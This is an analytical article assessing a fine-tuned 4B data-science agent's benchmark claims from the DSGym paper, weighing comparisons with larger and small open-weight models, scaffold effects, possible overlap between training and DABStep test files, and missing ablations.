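Taken literally, the announcement's claim is false. Kimi K2 is also an open-weight model, and it did better on QRData, DAEval and DSBio. On the easy DABStep questions, the two models tied with 56 out of 72 right each. The 4B model did better only on the hard DABStep questions, with 125 right to Kimi K2's 109. That lead may be luck, because it would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if both models answered at least 84 of the same questions correctly. This calculation also assumes the questions are unrelated, which they are not.

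The result is still impressive for a 4B model. The model's general average is higher than that of every other open-weight model in the paper except Kimi K2. The models it beats include DeepSeek-V3.1 (59.5) and Qwen3-Coder (58.7), which has 120 times as many parameters. With DSBio included, DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 0.1 points higher than the 4B model.

The claim about GPT-4o is half true. The 4B model beat it on both DABStep sets, though by only three questions on the easy one, and scored lower on QRData, DAEval and DSBio. The 4B model's higher average comes entirely from the hard DABStep questions, since without them GPT-4o averages 75.4 and the 4B model 74.4.

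GPT-4o was also a weak baseline. The version tested was 17 months old, and it scored lowest of all the large models on the hard DABStep questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the 4B model on all five sets.

### Against other small agents

The claim about small models fits the table, since the 4B model has the best score of the small models on every set. Its lead over DataMind-7B is large on QRData (149 right answers against 123) and on the hard DABStep questions (125 against 9), and the training questions came from these two benchmarks. Its leads on DAEval (0.4 points) and DSBio (five questions out of 90) are small and could be due to chance.

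DataMind-7B also started from an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, according to *EvoDS*. DSGym's second fine-tuned model started from the same model, so comparing its scores with DataMind-7B's would be a much more direct test of which project had the better training data, but those scores are missing.

The Jupyter Agent figures are copied from its developers. They match Hugging Face's documentation for a version based on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whereas the 4B model started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Hugging Face fine-tuned the Instruct version too, and it reached 75% on the easy DABStep questions, only two questions behind the 4B model. That figure is a little flattering, because it is the best of four training lengths:

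| Epochs | Easy DABStep score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 63.89% |
| 3 | 73.61% |
| 5 | 75.00% |
| 7 | 70.83% |

The scaffold makes the comparison even less certain. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 38.67% on these questions in Hugging Face's first tests and 52.78% after the team simplified the scaffold. In DSGym it scored 58.33%. If the scaffold alone can change a score by 20 points, a seven-point lead over a copied figure is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Within each project's own scaffold, training added 22 points for Jupyter Agent and 19 for the 4B model.

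On the hard questions, however, the gap between 33.07% and 3.4% is far too large for the scaffold alone to explain. Hugging Face trained on about 51,000 synthetic notebooks, and DSGym trained on 2,000 examples. DSGym's examples may have been more demanding, since Hugging Face acknowledges that its own focused on easier questions. But DSGym's examples also included DABStep's own files.

### Training and testing on the same files

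The example questions used to create DSGym's training data came from QRData and DABStep, and all of DABStep's questions share one set of files. DSGym also tests models on all 450 questions in DABStep's main benchmark, so any example question taken from those 450 was also a test question.

The agents did not see the example's answer, and a filter removed new questions that reworded the example. But the DSGym paper does not describe checking the new questions against the rest of the test.

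One of DABStep's questions, quoted by Hugging Face, shows why that matters. The agent is given a merchant called Crossfit Hanna and a code that describes how a card payment was authorised, and has to work out which other code would have been cheapest for the merchant's customers to use in 2023. If the training data contained the same question about a different merchant, the agent could not repeat the answer, but the program needed to find it would be the same apart from one name. A model that had imitated a correct solution would already have practised opening the right files and applying the fee rules, so it could answer the test question without really understanding the manual.

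Developers of leading DABStep agents have deliberately used this kind of practice. daily.dev's *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* explains that a team at NVIDIA reached first place by having a large model write reusable functions based on sample tasks, which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then used to answer questions. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (Gao, 2026) describes how the database company OceanBase also topped the ranking, using tested code templates and fixed definitions of business measures. Its agent tried different versions of the logic, compared them with known answers and kept those that performed best.

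Both systems store what they have learned in code, while a fine-tuned model stores it in its parameters. Either system would suit a company that asks hundreds of questions about the same records, but might not suit a company with different records.

The 4B model's other results suggest that practice helped. On the hard DABStep questions, it came second among all the models in the DSGym paper, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. On DSBio, where it had no such practice, it scored below every large model.

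Still, training on unrelated data can also raise DABStep scores. In *DataPraxis*, Jia, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B on 5,000 trajectories, with questions drawn from 500 datasets from sites such as Kaggle and GitHub. The model's score on the hard questions rose from 26.46% to 49.74%, a gain of 23 points, compared with 30 for the 4B model. But before fine-tuning, their model could already answer a quarter of these questions, while Qwen3-4B could answer almost none. Familiarity with the files therefore probably explains much, but not necessarily all, of the 4B model's gain on DABStep.

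The researchers could settle this by training the model again without the DABStep examples. Outsiders could instead change the fee rules, rename the columns and calculate new answers. If the model's score fell from 33% to near its original 3%, that would mean it had mostly learned this particular set of files, while a score still near 33% would mean it had learned to read a complicated manual and apply it.

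The overlap is probably less serious for QRData, because only some of its many datasets supplied examples. The authors could check this without new training by splitting the existing QRData results according to whether each question's files appeared in the training data.

### Signs of more general improvement

None of the example questions came from DAEval, so it is a fairer test. The model's score on it rose from 64.47% to 86.19%, or about 39 more correct answers out of 181. The 95% margin of error on that gain is roughly nine percentage points, so the gain is almost certainly real.

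*EvoDS* found a similar effect with an 8-billion-parameter model. On DABench, which DSGym filtered to make DAEval, supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score from 67.3% to 87.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 91.1%. Small models seem able to learn to answer short analysis questions mostly by imitation.

Some of the gain may come from learning to use the scaffold rather than to analyse data. DAEval requires answers in a strict format, so a correct calculation in the wrong format earns no credit. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 67.3% on DABench in *EvoDS* and 80.54% in *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), so the lower score evidently understated the model's ability. Counting format errors before and after DSGym's training would show how much of the 4B model's improvement came from getting the format right.

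DSBio is the strictest test of transfer because the training examples contained no biology. After fine-tuning, the model answered 19 of the 90 questions correctly, up from 6. The evidence for an improvement is weakest if the fine-tuned model missed all six questions it had previously answered correctly and got 19 others right. Even then, if training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 6 would happen only about 1.5% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher because questions from the same biology paper are related, but luck is an unlikely explanation.

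The habit of looking at the data first is probably what transferred, but a model can have that habit without knowing which tissue can substitute for blood. The 4B model still answered only 21% of DSBio questions correctly, half as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.

### Experiments that would make the claim stronger

The researchers report one fine-tuned 4B model and one score on each set. Retraining the model with the examples in a different order, or repeating the tests, could give a somewhat different result. The DSGym paper lists Qwen2.5-7B's DSBio score as 4.44% in one table and 5.56% in another. This difference of one question could reflect variation between two runs, or it could be a mistake.

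The paper also lacks ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much that part contributed. It has no results for a model trained on all 3,700 questions without the quality filter, or on 500 examples instead of 2,000. Either result would help show whether so few examples were enough because of the careful filtering.

Jia and colleagues offer a good model for such a test. They trained the same starting models on 5,000 of their own examples and on 5,000 of DataMind's, using the same scaffold. They also had a current model write new solutions to DataMind's questions, so that old solutions would not put DataMind at a disadvantage. These are the results for the 27-billion-parameter model:

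| Training data | DABStep, hard | JobBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.46 | 38.5 |
| DataMind | 38.36 | 37.9 |
| DataPraxis | 49.74 | 51.9 |

JobBench tests whether agents can analyse varied material and produce the documents that different occupations need. DataMind's examples raised the DABStep score by 12 points but didn't raise the JobBench score. A better DABStep score therefore doesn't guarantee better work on other tasks, even if no files overlap. DSGym could include the same comparison for Qwen3-4B.

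Kaggle results for the fine-tuned model are missing too, although DSGym was built to test prediction as well as analysis. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B did poorly in the hard competitions. Longer runs and better checking might have helped, but training only on analysis questions might have made the model worse at prediction.

*EvoDS* shows that small models can improve at this work. On ten competitions from MLE-Dojo, its 8-billion-parameter model scored 0 without training, 0.188 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.311 after reinforcement learning. But unlike DSGym's, its training data included other Kaggle-style tasks.

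### Small data science agents in late 2026

No outside group seems to have published a test of the 4B model. *EvoDS*, *VeriGraph* and *DataPraxis* all compare open-weight data agents, but none includes it. Any comparison with its newer rivals therefore relies on tests with different scaffolds and questions.

DABench offers the closest match. The first column of scores comes from *EvoDS* and the second from *VeriGraph*.

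| Agent | Parameters | EvoDS tests | VeriGraph tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoDS | 8 billion | 91.1% | – |
| DataMind-14B | 14 billion | 87.6% | – |
| VeriGraph | 8 billion | – | 86.0% |
| DeepAnalyze | 8 billion | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| DataMind-7B | 7 billion | 82.9% | 83.3% (size not stated) |

DeepAnalyze scored ten points lower in one set of tests than in the other, so small differences between agents are not reliable. DataMind-7B allows a rough comparison between EvoDS and the 4B model. In DSGym's tests, DataMind-7B and the 4B model were almost level on DAEval. EvoDS beat DataMind-7B by eight points in its own tests, so it is probably better than the 4B model at short analysis questions. However, EvoDS has twice as many parameters as the 4B model, and its developers let it save useful tools from one question for the next. Without saved tools, it scored 89.4%.

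VeriGraph's strength is that users can check its work. The agent records which calculation supports each statement in its answer and which statements it used to reach a conclusion. Jin and colleagues measured the share of each agent's claims that a reader could support from the evidence the agent provided. The share was 87.6% for VeriGraph, 71.6% for DataMind and 61.4% for DeepAnalyze. A user who has to defend a number might prefer checkable work to a few more points of accuracy.

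Scientific tasks remain difficult for agents of this size. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data-driven scientific work, EvoDS solved 11.8% of the tasks and DataMind-14B solved 1%. The EvoDS paper attributes its agent's limits to the base model's scientific knowledge, which is consistent with the 4B model's modest score on DSBio.

DABStep has moved on much further. When it was introduced, the most capable agents reached only 16%, according to Adyen. These are scores for open-weight models from *DataPraxis*, with the 4B model's January result for comparison:

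| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 84.72% | 69.58% |
| DataPraxis-27B | 83.33% | 49.74% |
| DataPraxis-35B-A3B | 81.94% | 47.09% |
| 4B model (in DSGym) | 77.78% | 33.07% |

The first three ran in Claude Code, so part of their advantage may come from the scaffold. But Kimi K3 scored more than twice as high as the 4B model and beat Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest proprietary model in the *DataPraxis* comparison, which scored 53.70%. By late 2026, the 4B model no longer led open-weight models on any of the sets where it had led or tied in January.

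The 4B model still has the advantage of needing much less memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, it takes about 8 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop, which is useful for people who cannot send their data to an outside service. DataPraxis-35B-A3B takes about 70 gigabytes, because a computer has to hold all 35 billion parameters in memory even though the model uses only 3 billion at a time and so needs slightly less computation per token than the 4B model. The 4B model may also still be the best of its size on DABStep's hard questions, since neither *EvoDS* nor *VeriGraph* reports a score on them.
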